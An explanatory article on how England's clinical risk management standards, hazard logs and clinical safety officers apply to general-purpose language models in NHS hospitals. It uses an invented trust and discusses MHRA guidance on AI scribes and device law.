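# Clinical safety cases and hazard logs for general-purpose language models in health care

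## What the clinical risk management standards require

A clinical safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a health IT system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In England, two national standards require one. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers that develop and maintain a system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it, including hospitals, general practices and social care providers. Both also require a hazard log, a maintained record of the ways the system could harm a patient, and a clinical safety officer (CSO), a registered clinician who is responsible for the work. "DCB" stands for Data Co-ordination Board, which approved the current versions.

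The standards date from when health software did a fixed set of jobs. A general-purpose language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, will attempt almost any task a user describes, and staff find clinical uses for it that its maker never listed. A hospital that buys one for clinical work still needs a hazard log and a safety case, and its first difficulty is deciding what they should cover.

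### Origin and legal force

The NHS adopted the two standards in 2009 to manage the harm that faulty or unintentionally misused digital products can do to patients. It first published them as DSCN 14/2009 and DSCN 18/2009, according to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*. Older contracts may also call the manufacturers' standard ISB 0129 or SCCI 0129, which the consultancy Safehand lists as former names in its glossary entry *scci 0129*.

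The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, took effect on 1 July 2018. Their main change was to cover software that counts as a medical device and forms part of a health IT system. The European Union had passed a new Medical Devices Regulation the year before, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official directory entry for DCB0129, also cites evidence that devices using software needed clinical risk assessment. A six-step test determines whether a product is in scope.

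The legal basis is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which allows the Secretary of State and NHS England to publish "information standards" for processing information in health and adult social care. As first enacted, the section required public bodies with health or care functions, and private providers working under arrangements with them, to "have regard to" a published standard. In English public law this is weaker than a duty to obey, but the body must give the document proper consideration and needs good reason to depart from it. The list does not include software companies. The obligation applies to them indirectly, through purchasing, because requirement 2.5.1 of DCB0160 requires a health organisation buying a system to ensure that both the manufacturer and the system comply with DCB0129.

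Parliament has since strengthened section 250 twice. An amendment in the Health and Care Act 2022, in force since 7 July 2025, replaced "have regard to" with "must comply". Another, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, has since 5 February 2026 allowed the duty of compliance to extend to IT providers. Health and care bodies must still only have regard to the 2018 versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the background paper to a consultation held in 2026, though future revisions will probably use the new powers. This appears to be because the "must comply" duty took effect together with new regulations on how the authorities make an information standard, and the 2018 versions predate those regulations by seven years.

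In practice the standards have more force than the statute suggests. NHS guidance for developers states that adopters will not be able to use a product that cannot meet DCB0129. Suppliers who go through the assessment described in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* must submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. Officials therefore tend to call the standards mandatory, as does *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), a guide for NHS buyers by a regulatory specialist at NHS England. The word is accurate for procurement but overstates the legal requirement. The arrangement is weakest when software is adopted without a purchase, for instance when staff open free accounts, because no contract then obliges the maker to meet the standards.

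The standards are being revised. NHS England held eleven focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All of the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and all named AI governance as a critical gap. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The day before, a national commission on the regulation of health care AI published its report. According to a summary by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the report's central conclusion is that regulation and assurance must become more proportionate, more system-wide and attentive to a product's whole lifecycle (*What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Until a new edition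 of the standards appears, hospitals that deploy a language model have to use documents written in 2018.

### From plan to monitoring

The manufacturer and the deploying organisation go through much the same risk management cycle, the manufacturer for the product in general and the deploying organisation for the product as used in its own wards or consulting rooms.

The work starts with a clinical risk management plan, which sets out who will do what, who may approve a release, and the organisation's criteria for an acceptable risk. Setting the criteria early matters because a team that has already built the product will be tempted to accept whatever risk remains.

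The team then writes down the scope: what the system does, who uses it, for which patients, in what setting, and how it connects to other systems. For the prescribing system, the scope might be the ordering of medicines for adult inpatients by doctors and qualified prescribers, with allergies drawn from the patient's record. All later steps depend on this description because the team can look for hazards only in functions and uses it knows about.

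A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient. To find hazards, clinicians, engineers and users usually meet in a workshop, take the system's functions one at a time and ask what would happen if each went wrong. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, an introduction for general practices, lists several methods for this, including the structured what-if technique and functional failure analysis. In the prescribing system, for example, a recorded allergy might not appear on the screen, and a doctor might then prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The cause could be a broken link to the record, or a layout that hides the allergy field until the user scrolls down.

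For each hazard, the team estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, looks up the risk rating in a matrix, and compares the rating with the criteria in the plan. If the risk is too high, the team adds controls, which are measures that make the hazard less likely or its harm less severe. For example, the software could display a warning, or it could refuse any prescription until the allergy record has loaded. The manufacturer could also instruct hospitals to train prescribers to ask every patient about allergies. This last control is called a transferred control because the manufacturer relies on the hospital to read about it and carry it out. The team then estimates the risk again with the controls in place. The remaining risk is called the residual risk.

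The clinical safety case report presents the argument and evidence as they stand at a given point, such as a release. The CSO reviews it, and the organisation records its decision to accept the residual risk and release the system. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026), Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, describes this as a decision that an organisation takes on its patients' behalf.

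After release, the organisation monitors the system and keeps a log of safety incidents. If an incident suggests that a risk estimate was wrong, the team revises the estimate. NHS England advises practices to report incidents to the manufacturer, the commissioner and the national reporting service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, because every other practice using the same software may well have the same fault. Maintaining and retiring the system also carry risks, so the team revisits the scope after a significant change.

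The deploying organisation's risk management builds on the manufacturer's. A general practice, for example, has to understand the manufacturer's assessment and then form its own. Concentric, which makes a digital consent system, offers hospitals a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. Under the template, the hospital writes an addendum to the manufacturer's report and keeps its own hazard log. Its CSO approves both before the system goes live, and the hospital reviews them each year along with any updates to the product. Local organisations keep their duty to assess risk even when there is a national assessment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the formal assurance for online triage systems took place nationally, but each practice still had to work out which risks and mitigations applied to it.

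### What the clinician, the log and the safety case are for

The manufacturer and the deploying organisation each name a CSO, so a system in use normally has two. The CSO must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The role makes an identifiable person responsible for clinical judgement. Engineers can report how often a screen fails to load an allergy, for example, but the CSO has to decide whether that rate is tolerable for patients on a surgical ward. The hospital's CSO is also the natural person to read what the manufacturer's CSO has approved.

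The hazard log is a working document that lists each hazard with its possible clinical effects, its controls and the final assessment of risk. The safety case relies on it. NHS England requires suppliers to document each hazard in the log from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The manufacturer first uses the log to track which hazards it has dealt with. The deploying organisation then uses it to find the controls it is now responsible for, and as a starting point for its own log.

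The safety case is the argument that connects these entries, and the safety case report presents it. The manufacturer must supply its report to any deploying organisation that asks for it. The hospital's own report is for the people inside the hospital who decide whether to go live. NHS England says a deploying organisation must be able to make an informed risk assessment from the supplier's documents. A report that lists hazards and declares them all acceptable without giving reasons does not meet this requirement, even if it follows the template exactly.

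### Arguing that a system is safe

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and petrochemicals, defence and the railways adopted them before health care did (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*). Sujan and colleagues contrast a compliance-based approach, in which people presume that a product is safe once its maker has shown that it follows specified technical standards, with the risk-based approach that a safety case normally takes. Under the risk-based approach, the maker must show that it has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. They liken a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains why the results justify the conclusion.

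One project set out to build a safety case for software by the Danish company Corti that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. Handlers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests, so the potential benefit is large. However, the Welsh Ambulance Service takes calls in Welsh as well as English, and few cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh, which leaves little material to train on. A general technical standard for speech recognition would be unlikely to mention Welsh, but in the safety case the developer must argue, with evidence, that the system can handle such calls.

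The safety argument also has to cover the service and the people in it, not only the software. Sujan and colleagues cite a Danish trial in which software recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers, but its alerts did not significantly improve the handlers' performance. The alerts may have been wrong so often that handlers lost confidence in them, or the handlers may already have been performing about as well as they could. Whatever the cause, a safety case that used the software's accuracy as proof of safer calls would have been unsound.

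One weakness of a risk-based argument is that nobody can say in the abstract how safe is safe enough. Sujan and colleagues say that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe", and propose the more modest aim of making a system's risks explicit. Writing a safety case can also become a compliance exercise. Flashman argues that the two standards are the right instrument, but that in practice organisations complete the documents to satisfy procurement. A manufacturer can then comply with DCB0129, in the sense that a buyer finds the expected files, without having argued that its system is safe.

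### How ISO 14971 differs

Many makers of health software already follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It shares the basic method: find the hazards, evaluate the risks, control them and keep records throughout the product's life. A manufacturer that has done this work can reuse much of it, but where DCB0129 applies it must still meet that standard as well. The differences that matter to a hospital, drawn from Shahidipour's comparison, are these:

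| | DCB0129 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Health IT systems in the NHS in England | Medical devices worldwide, including software |
| Whose harm counts | Patients | Patients, users and the wider environment |
| Clinical input | A named clinical safety officer | A suitable clinician on the risk team, with no CSO |
| What the buyer receives | The clinical safety case report, with any transferred controls | The residual risks, in the instructions, manual or labelling |
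| The buyer's own assessment | A companion standard, DCB0160 | Little, as it is mainly for manufacturers |

ISO 14971 covers a broader range of harms, including injuries to nurses from a device. For a hospital judging a product, though, the row on what the buyer receives matters most. A maker that follows only ISO 14971 may keep its risk file to itself. The hospital then learns which risks remain, but not why the maker believes it has dealt with the others or which uses it had in mind when it reached that view, which are the first things a hospital needs to know about a language model.

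### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is a neural network trained on very large quantities of text, first to predict how a passage continues and later to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a week of ward notes, translate a leaflet, draft a clinic letter or suggest an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, without being programmed for each task. It generates each answer anew, so the same request can produce different wording and sometimes different content. An answer may include statements that the source does not support (fabrication) or leave out clinically relevant information (omission), and still read as fluently as a correct one. A few companies train and serve the most capable models. Other companies build health products on top of them, and some hospitals give all their staff a chat assistant.

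General-purpose language models are hard to fit into the risk management cycle because every stage depends on an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting the maker specifies for a product. The scope describes that use, the what-if questions go through its functions, and the safety case claims acceptable safety for that use alone. A prescribing system has a long but finite list of functions. A chat assistant can be seen as having one function, replying to text, which is too broad for what-if questions, or as having as many functions as its users can think of. The maker cannot list these beforehand, and the hospital learns of many only after release, as emergent uses, meaning clinical uses that users find and nobody specified in advance. A maker can write a narrow intended use or forbid clinical use in its terms, which makes the paperwork manageable but does little to change what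 doctors type into the assistant. NHS England accepts that AI brings new kinds of risk that the current standards do not adequately address.

### An illustrative hospital trust

The hospital trust in this example, its suppliers and all figures are invented. The trust, an NHS body that runs one or more hospitals, licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. The assistant's seller built it on a model that another company, the base-model supplier, trains and serves. The trust approves one clinical use, drafting discharge summaries, which are letters that tell a patient's GP what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what needs following up. The assistant drafts 2,000 summaries a week, and a doctor checks and signs each one.

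The standards seem to fit at first. The trust is the deploying organisation, and the company that sells the assistant looks like the manufacturer. The base-model supplier has no contract with the trust, so the purchasing requirement in DCB0160 does not directly cover that supplier. The manufacturer's safety case report describes a tool for drafting and summarising documents. The trust's clinical safety officer reads the report and adds local hazards, such as a summary that fails to mention that the ward stopped a patient's blood thinner. The officer then records the signing doctor's check as a control and approves the release.

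Some weeks later the trust finds that staff are also asking the assistant about drug doses. The software has not changed and could answer such questions from its first day, but this use creates a different hazard. A doctor checking a draft summary can compare it with the patient's notes and has often met the patient, whereas a doctor asking for a dose is probably unsure and may have nothing on the screen to compare the answer with. The doctor's check, which the trust relied on as its main control, is therefore weakest where a mistake could reach the patient within the hour. Neither safety case covers this use, and neither hazard log has an entry for a wrong dose in reply to a question. The trust cannot simply block every request that mentions a dose, because discharge summaries contain many doses.

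## Deciding whether the standards apply and who counts as the manufacturer

Before a hospital appoints a safety officer or opens a hazard log, it has to know whether the two standards cover the software and which organisation must do the manufacturer's share of the work. Both answers are usually obvious for a prescribing system. They are harder to determine for a language model because they depend partly on how people use the software and partly on what its maker has said it is for, which can differ greatly for a chat assistant.

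### The six-step test

The official test comes from NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT until NHS England absorbed it in 2023, last edited the test in August 2022, a few months before chat assistants became widely available.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a public health or care body, or a private provider working for one, develop or deploy any of the product for use in England? | Go to step 2 | Standards recommended only |
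| 2 | Does it support health or adult social care services in England? | Go to step 3 | Standards recommended only |
| 3 | Does it influence, support or manage patients' direct care in real time or near-real time? | Go to step 4 | Standards recommended only |
| 4 | Does the maker place it on the market as a medical device, or as an accessory to one? | Device regulations apply; go to step 5 | Standards mandatory |
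| 5 | Does the device form part of a health IT system? | Standards mandatory as well; go to step 6 | Standards not mandatory |
| 6 | Does the device connect to the organisation's IT infrastructure? | Consider ISO/IEC 80001-1, on the risks of connecting systems | No further action |

Step 1 excludes only products that are private from start to finish, so a privately developed product stays in scope if an NHS service deploys it. Step 2 removes wellbeing and lifestyle apps, such as one meant to make brushing your teeth fun, and step 3 removes software that deals with whole populations, such as statistical reporting tools. For step 5, NHS Digital gives the example of QRisk3, a cardiovascular risk calculator, inside a GP's desktop software. It gives the dosing algorithm in an infusion pump as an example of a device that the standards do not cover. The difference between steps 5 and 6 depends on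 two words defined in NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions*. "Implemented" means built into a system, and "integrated" means connected to the network.

A maker that says its product is not a medical device remains subject to the standards, because a "no" at step 4 makes them mandatory (in the sense that health bodies must have regard to them). Shahidipour confirms that the standards do not apply to device software outside a health IT system, even when the NHS deploys it. Device law governs that software, but the hospital is not entitled to the clinical safety case report. NHS Digital (2022) recommends the standards for every product that supports health or social care, except software inside a physical device, but a recommendation gives a buyer little basis for demanding compliance.

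The first three steps mostly concern how people use the product, but step 4 concerns only what the maker intends, so its answer has to come from device law.

### The maker's stated purpose

Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The claims on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material, including websites and sales presentations, establish the maker's intention. Neither the technology nor the setting determines whether software is a device. Software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen is not a device, even if a doctor relies on it heavily.

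The most detailed official application of this rule to language models is the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July. It covers ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft notes from it, and many of which now run on general-purpose models. The MHRA leaves a scribe outside device law if it produces only the following, for a clinician to review:

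- a transcript of the consultation;
- a summary of the consultation;
- structured data, such as draft entries for a list of current medicines;
- suggested clinical codes that match conditions named in the conversation;
- a draft letter or discharge summary, which may include information from the patient's electronic record.

The exemption applies only if the product adds no clinical judgement of its own. A scribe that suggests the code for asthma because the doctor said "asthma" is exempt, since it is only matching words. It is not exempt if its maker intends it to infer asthma from a description of wheezing.

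Three of the MHRA's four examples of scribes that are devices follow easily from this. One offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses and treatments, another analyses test results to recommend a diagnosis, and another files its notes without review and orders tests by itself. The fourth only summarises and has the same function as an exempt product, but it is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

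If a maker promotes a feature that suggests treatments, a notice that the product is not for diagnosis will not exempt it from device law. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects makers to address foreseeable misuse through design first. However, it accepts that misuse and unintended output do not by themselves change a product's intended purpose. If a doctor gets an exempt AI scribe to propose a diagnosis, the scribe remains exempt, although its maker may have to explain why the design allowed it.

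If a scribe counts as a medical device, its class determines who checks its compliance. A device that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis is in class IIa, and an outside body must certify it. Most other scribes that count as devices would be in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers generally declare their own compliance.

A product's regulatory status can also change after a hospital has bought it. In their letter to trusts, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA told boards to have a process for reviewing any change in functionality that might alter that status. Contracts should give the trust rights to manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the underlying model.

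### Four deployments

**A doctor with a personal chatbot account.** A hospital doctor pays for a chatbot and uses it on the ward to check a diagnosis. Step 1 of the test is hard to apply here. The doctor works for a public body, but the trust has neither bought nor approved the product, so on the natural reading nobody has deployed it and DCB0160 binds no organisation. National guidance for adopters does not cover this case either, since NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is expressly not for individuals who use tools outside their organisation's supervision. If the trust reimbursed the subscription, or told staff that they could use such accounts for patients, it would find it hard to argue that it had deployed nothing, even though the software had not changed.

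**The trust's organisation-wide assistant.** The invented trust that licenses an assistant for all its staff plainly passes steps 1 and 2. At step 3, the supplier would have a weak argument if it claimed that a discharge summary is an administrative record, because a GP who reads that the ward has stopped a blood thinner will act on it. At step 4, the supplier does not market the assistant as a device, and the MHRA's treatment of scribes that draft discharge summaries suggests that it does not have to. The standards are therefore mandatory.

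The questions about drug doses lead to the same result. They make step 3 easier and leave step 4 unchanged, because the staff's use does not alter the seller's stated purpose. The test shows that the standards cover the assistant, but it does not reveal that the existing safety cases omit this use.

NHS England faces a real version of this problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. In *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, NHS England planned to reach more than 500,000 staff by October 2026, and expected doctors to draft letters with Copilot and ward clerks to use it for discharge processes. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that the software is not a clinical system, and that staff may use it for clinical administration but must not use it for clinical decisions or to interpret health data. But NHS England also says that a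 clinical safety case and hazard log are available for it. In *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, Flashman said that NHS England had apparently completed the DCB0129 work and asked where it was. The existence of these documents suggests that NHS England considers clinical administration close enough to patient care to need them, which supports a "yes" at step 3 for the invented trust.

**An ambient scribe built on another company's model.** A trust that buys a scribe answers yes to the first three steps, and the outcome then depends on the scribe's intended use. If the scribe only transcribes and summarises, it is not a device and the standards are mandatory. If its maker adds suggested diagnoses, it becomes a device and the trust goes on to step 5. A scribe that comes as a function of the electronic patient record is part of a health IT system, but a separate product that sends its notes to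 the record through an interface might only be connected to one. On a strict reading, adding a riskier feature could therefore take a standalone scribe outside the scope of the standards.

In its scribe guidance, NHS England states that safety requirements apply to all digital products used in the NHS, whether or not they are devices, and tells buyers to make sure that the supplier has completed DCB0129. This is hard to reconcile with Shahidipour's narrower reading of the rules on standalone devices. A supplier would be unwise to rely on that reading, since most trusts will ask for the documents anyway.

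When a patient at home asks a consumer chatbot about chest pain, the chatbot falls outside the mandate at step 1 because no public body developed or deployed it. The standards are only recommended to the company, which may not think of itself as working in health care. If an NHS body commissioned a version of the chatbot for its patients, that version would fall within the mandate at step 1. In either case, device law could apply only if the maker claims a medical purpose. The threshold for requiring outside certification would then be lower than for professional tools. The MHRA says an indicative diagnosis from a product aimed at lay users may count as direct diagnosis, which requires that certification.

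### When the base-model supplier disclaims clinical use

Companies that train general-purpose models can exclude clinical use in their terms, but a health product built on such a model can still have a manufacturer. NHS Digital defines the manufacturer as whoever is responsible for designing, packaging or labelling a digital product, for assembling a system, or for adapting a product before it goes on the market or into service, even if a third party does the work on their behalf.

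A company that rents a model, adds a microphone, a set of instructions and an interface, and sells the result as a scribe has done most of these things, so it is the manufacturer regardless of the model supplier's terms. Device regulators already deal with a similar arrangement. The MHRA's *Virtual manufacturing of medical devices* uses "virtual manufacturer" for an organisation that sources a product entirely from another company and puts its own name on it, which makes that organisation responsible for the product.

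The seller of the invented trust's assistant is in the same position. It has the manufacturer's duties without all of the manufacturer's knowledge. It did not choose the training data and cannot inspect how the model reaches an answer, and the base-model supplier may replace the model on its own timetable. The seller can test the output, restrict what users can ask for, and negotiate advance notice of changes. If the supplier refuses to give notice, the seller has to record that as a cause of hazards and decide whether its other controls are good enough. In its 2026 consultation on the standards, NHS England asked whether they should extend to integration with third-party systems and to accountability for risks that pass between systems, which suggests that the present text does not settle the matter.

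The new power to bind IT providers could apply to the supplier of the base model. According to *Overview of the Act*, part of the official notes to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the power covers providers of IT "used, or intended for use" in connection with health or adult social care in England. A supplier that forbids clinical use can say that it never intended its model for that purpose, but the power may still cover it if people use the model in care anyway. If NHS England uses the power, it will have to decide how far up the supply chain to apply it, because binding every company whose software a nurse might open would be unworkable.

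One of the four deployments, a doctor using a personal account, has no manufacturer, because no company has built a health product, the base-model supplier has disclaimed clinical use, and the trust has put nothing into service. The patient can still sue. NHS England warns that if nobody can establish which party is liable, or if the supplier lacks cover, a negligence claim may fall on the trust because it cannot delegate its duty of care. The trust may therefore have to pay for harm from a system for which it holds no safety documents. NHS England adds that there is little case law on AI products.

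### The trust that writes its own prompts

Configuring an assistant can amount to designing part of it. Suppose the invented trust's digital team writes a standing template for discharge summaries that every ward uses. The template specifies which medicines the assistant should list, how it should describe changes and whether it should propose follow-up.

One argument for treating the trust as a manufacturer is that the definition includes anyone who adapts a product before it goes into service. A template controls the output much as program code would, and the seller has never seen it. The standards already cover hospitals that write conventional software. Under a note to step 4, this includes software that a hospital makes and uses itself, even if the software qualifies as a device but is exempt from the device regulations. The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, the professional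 body for hospital scientists and engineers, advises in its *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) that software outside the device definition is still likely to be a health IT system. Also, if the trust does not analyse its own template as a designer would, nobody will, because the seller's safety case describes the assistant without the template.

The main argument against treating a trust as the manufacturer when it writes a prompt template is that hospitals have always configured software. They set up letter templates and order sets in their electronic records, and DCB0160 exists to cover the risks that local set-up adds. If each prompt template made the trust a manufacturer, it would need a second plan, hazard log and safety case report for work it already has to assess, probably with the same clinician. Many trusts would respond by writing fewer official templates, and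 doctors would type their own instructions instead, which is worse. Sellers could also answer any complaint by pointing out that the trust had altered the product. The wording of the definition is another argument, since it refers to adaptation before a product goes into service, and trusts will often revise their prompts afterwards.

Whether a trust that writes a template takes on the manufacturer's role probably depends on whether the template gives the assistant a function missing from the seller's safety case. A template that puts medicines before investigations is configuration, and DCB0160 is enough. A template that tells the assistant to suggest a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function creates a dosing tool that the seller never assessed, and the trust should do the manufacturer's work for it. The trust should also ask whether it has made a medical device, because it is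 now the organisation stating the tool's purpose. The case for doing both is stronger if the trust passes the template to a neighbouring hospital, which will need someone to supply a safety case.

The NHS has so far avoided the problem for Copilot by prohibition. The *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans staff from building or using "agents", customised assistants on the shared NHS system, for any clinical activity or with patient data. It still makes each organisation responsible for a local clinical safety assessment of every new or updated agent. This is a sensible precaution, because a ward could use an administrative agent for something else despite the ban.

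### The United States and the European Union

American and European device law also starts from what the maker intends the product to be used for, so a general-purpose model with no medical claims is not ordinarily a medical device under either. The differences appear when a company or hospital gives the model a clinical use.

Since 2016, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded from its definition of a device some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it. A product that returned a dose with no source or reasoning would be unlikely to meet this condition. The exclusion does not cover recommendations made to patients.

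The EU's Medical Devices Regulation defines intended purpose in much the same way as UK law, but how the regulation applies to scribes is less settled. The law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* that the MHRA's guidance covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies, and suggests that uncertainty about the EU's position may be the reason.

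The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses more directly who takes over the maker's duties. Companies that supply general-purpose models must give technical documentation to those who build on them. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, a category that includes many medical devices, takes on the duties of its provider. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A European hospital that made a diagnostic tool out of a general assistant could become the provider, and a disclaimer could release the original provider from helping it. English rules leave both the transfer of duties and the original provider's cooperation to interpretation and contract.

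### Whether medical advice should make a chatbot a device

The MHRA's guidance on scribes revived an argument about whether device law should judge software by what it does rather than by what its maker says about it. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, objected that a scribe does more than record, because it selects what to include in a summary and that selection can influence a diagnosis. Under the new guidance, similar products may face different rules depending on how they are marketed. The college also noted that the NHS had previously required suppliers to register their products as class I devices before joining its list of approved scribes, and warned that responsibility for errors would now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics said the decision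 relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

The argument is stronger for a chatbot that answers medical questions. The MHRA exempts reference software partly because a professional who consults it ultimately relies on their own knowledge. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a dose may not know the answer, and the reply is a recommendation for a particular patient, which a textbook doesn't give. A company that sold the same function as a dose calculator would be selling a medical device.

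The argument against a test based on function is that it would have no obvious limit. People put medical questions to search engines, so a rule based on the content of the answers would cover search engines too. Device law also requires a maker to show that its product performs as intended, and a model that will attempt any task has no defined performance to show. Its maker might respond by blocking all medical questions, which would also take away useful answers. A test based on stated purpose at least tells companies in advance which rules apply to them. In *Ambient voice technology regulation*, the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance.

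This reply is partly convincing for hospitals, because a product outside device law normally still falls under DCB0129 and DCB0160. These standards protect patients less than certification does, since no outside body has to approve the safety case, but they do require someone to write one. The reply is much less convincing for patients at home. If the maker of a consumer chatbot makes no medical claims, neither device law nor the standards apply, and the user has no clinician to check the answer.

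Existing law may cover more products than makers assume. The MHRA says that makers should consider what a reasonable user would expect of a product, given its design and presentation, and that implied claims count as well as explicit ones. If a company's terms of use ruled out medical advice but it promoted its chatbot with stories of patients who had found the right diagnosis, the company would struggle to rely on those terms. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission has recommended a clearer definition of a medical device.

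## Naming the clinician who answers for safety

Once a trust knows that the standards cover its assistant, it must appoint a clinical safety officer (CSO), and so must the company that sells the assistant. The role depends on a clinician understanding a system well enough to judge its risks, which is realistic for a prescribing system with a fixed list of functions. With an assistant built on a general-purpose model, the hospital's CSO will understand some risks better than anyone else but will have no way to investigate others.

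### Who can be a CSO

A CSO needs seniority, training in risk management and current registration with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors. In the questions for its 2026 consultation, NHS England also gives social workers as an example of people who can qualify. Because a CSO must be registered, they answer to a professional regulator as well as to an employer.

None of these conditions concerns AI. NHS England is planning a formal curriculum for clinical safety officers, and possibly accreditation, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026). For that report, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, visited six hospital trusts and spoke to four manufacturers.

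A small general practice may have nobody who qualifies for the role. NHS England suggests that the practice ask its commissioning organisation or its primary care network, a group of neighbouring practices, for advice. The regional health board may do some of the DCB0160 work, but the practice remains responsible for it.

### What the CSO approves and what executives decide

The CSO does or oversees the risk management work, which includes running hazard workshops, weighing the evidence that controls have reduced a risk, making sure staff keep proper records, and reviewing the plan, hazard log and safety case report. Top management (the board or executive team) has to provide the people and time for this work and decides whether to go live.

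Sources differ on what the CSO's signature means. In the consultation, NHS England says CSOs provide "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". But its clinical informatics team told HSSIB that a trust's CSO is accountable for "articulating the risk". By this account, the CSO describes the system, its hazards, the controls and the residual risk, and the executive team then decides whether to proceed. Other people described grey areas between the two roles to HSSIB and hoped the revised standards would remove them.

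According to Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer*, top management is always accountable for clinical safety, as in other safety-critical industries, although people often say that the CSO is personally accountable. This reading suits the business of Safehand, which provides CSOs for a fee, but it also matches what NHS England's team told HSSIB.

For a language model, a CSO can honestly sign only under the narrower reading. The CSO of the invented trust cannot certify that the assistant's answers about drug doses are safe, but can write that nobody has measured how often those answers are wrong, that the doctor asking may have nothing to check them against, and that the seller's safety case does not cover this use. An executive who then allows the use does so knowing these facts. If the CSO and the executive both treat the signature as a guarantee, the executive may never read what the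 CSO wrote.

### The manufacturer's CSO and the hospital's CSO

The two officers need the same qualifications but have different information. The manufacturer's CSO works alongside the engineers, can ask for more tests before a release, and hears about faults from every customer. The hospital's CSO knows the wards, the local set-up and the staff.

Local knowledge matters even for conventional software. HSSIB cites a national programme of tests on electronic prescribing systems. The programme found that trusts using the same manufacturer's system differed markedly in how well they prevented prescribing harm, and that local configuration and maintenance influenced this more than the manufacturer's design. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that their responsibility for safety ended once a hospital had configured the product. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must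 approve any change to safety-critical software, including configuration changes. In the invented trust, this division of responsibility would leave the hospital's CSO solely responsible for the safety of the template that the digital team wrote for discharge summaries.

The standards do not directly bind the base-model supplier, so it need not have a CSO. The seller's CSO therefore depends on the supplier much as the hospital's CSO depends on the seller, but has no right to a safety case report from the supplier.

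### Applying the duties to a language model

The table applies the hospital CSO's main duties to the invented trust's assistant.

| Duty | What still works | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Running hazard workshops | Ward staff can work through a known task, such as drafting a discharge summary | There is no complete list of functions to work through |
| Weighing evidence that controls work | The CSO can compare a sample of signed summaries with the patients' notes | The results apply only to the tasks and the model version in the sample |
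| Making sure staff follow and record the process | Much the same as for other software | The supplier can change the model without a visible release that would prompt a review |
| Reviewing the safety case report and hazard log | The CSO can check that the seller's stated use matches the use the trust approved | The CSO cannot check the seller's claims about the base model |

The parts of the clinical safety officer's role that still work mostly concern the hospital. The officer can watch how doctors use the assistant and might learn, for example, that on one ward they sign a whole day's drafts in the last half hour of a shift, which no supplier could discover by testing its model.

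The CSO can also read local incident reports, which are more useful than national ones. HSSIB searched about 540,000 records in the national reporting service and found 127 that specifically attributed an incident to electronic prescribing. Even those showed little about how the software had contributed. NHS England's patient safety team noted that a trust can learn more from its own reports because it knows which software was in use and what else was happening at the time. But staff still have to recognise that software played a part. If a doctor asks a chat assistant for a dose and then types the answer into the prescribing system, the incident report may describe only a prescribing error.

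A clinical safety officer cannot examine the base-model supplier's training data, or changes to the model that the supplier does not announce. The officer therefore cannot tell whether the model learned from outdated dosing guidance, or whether last month's test results still apply to the current model. Trust staff told HSSIB that manufacturers of prescribing systems did not always provide an updated safety case after an upgrade, and sometimes sent only a release note. A company that replaces a model on its own servers may not send even a release note.

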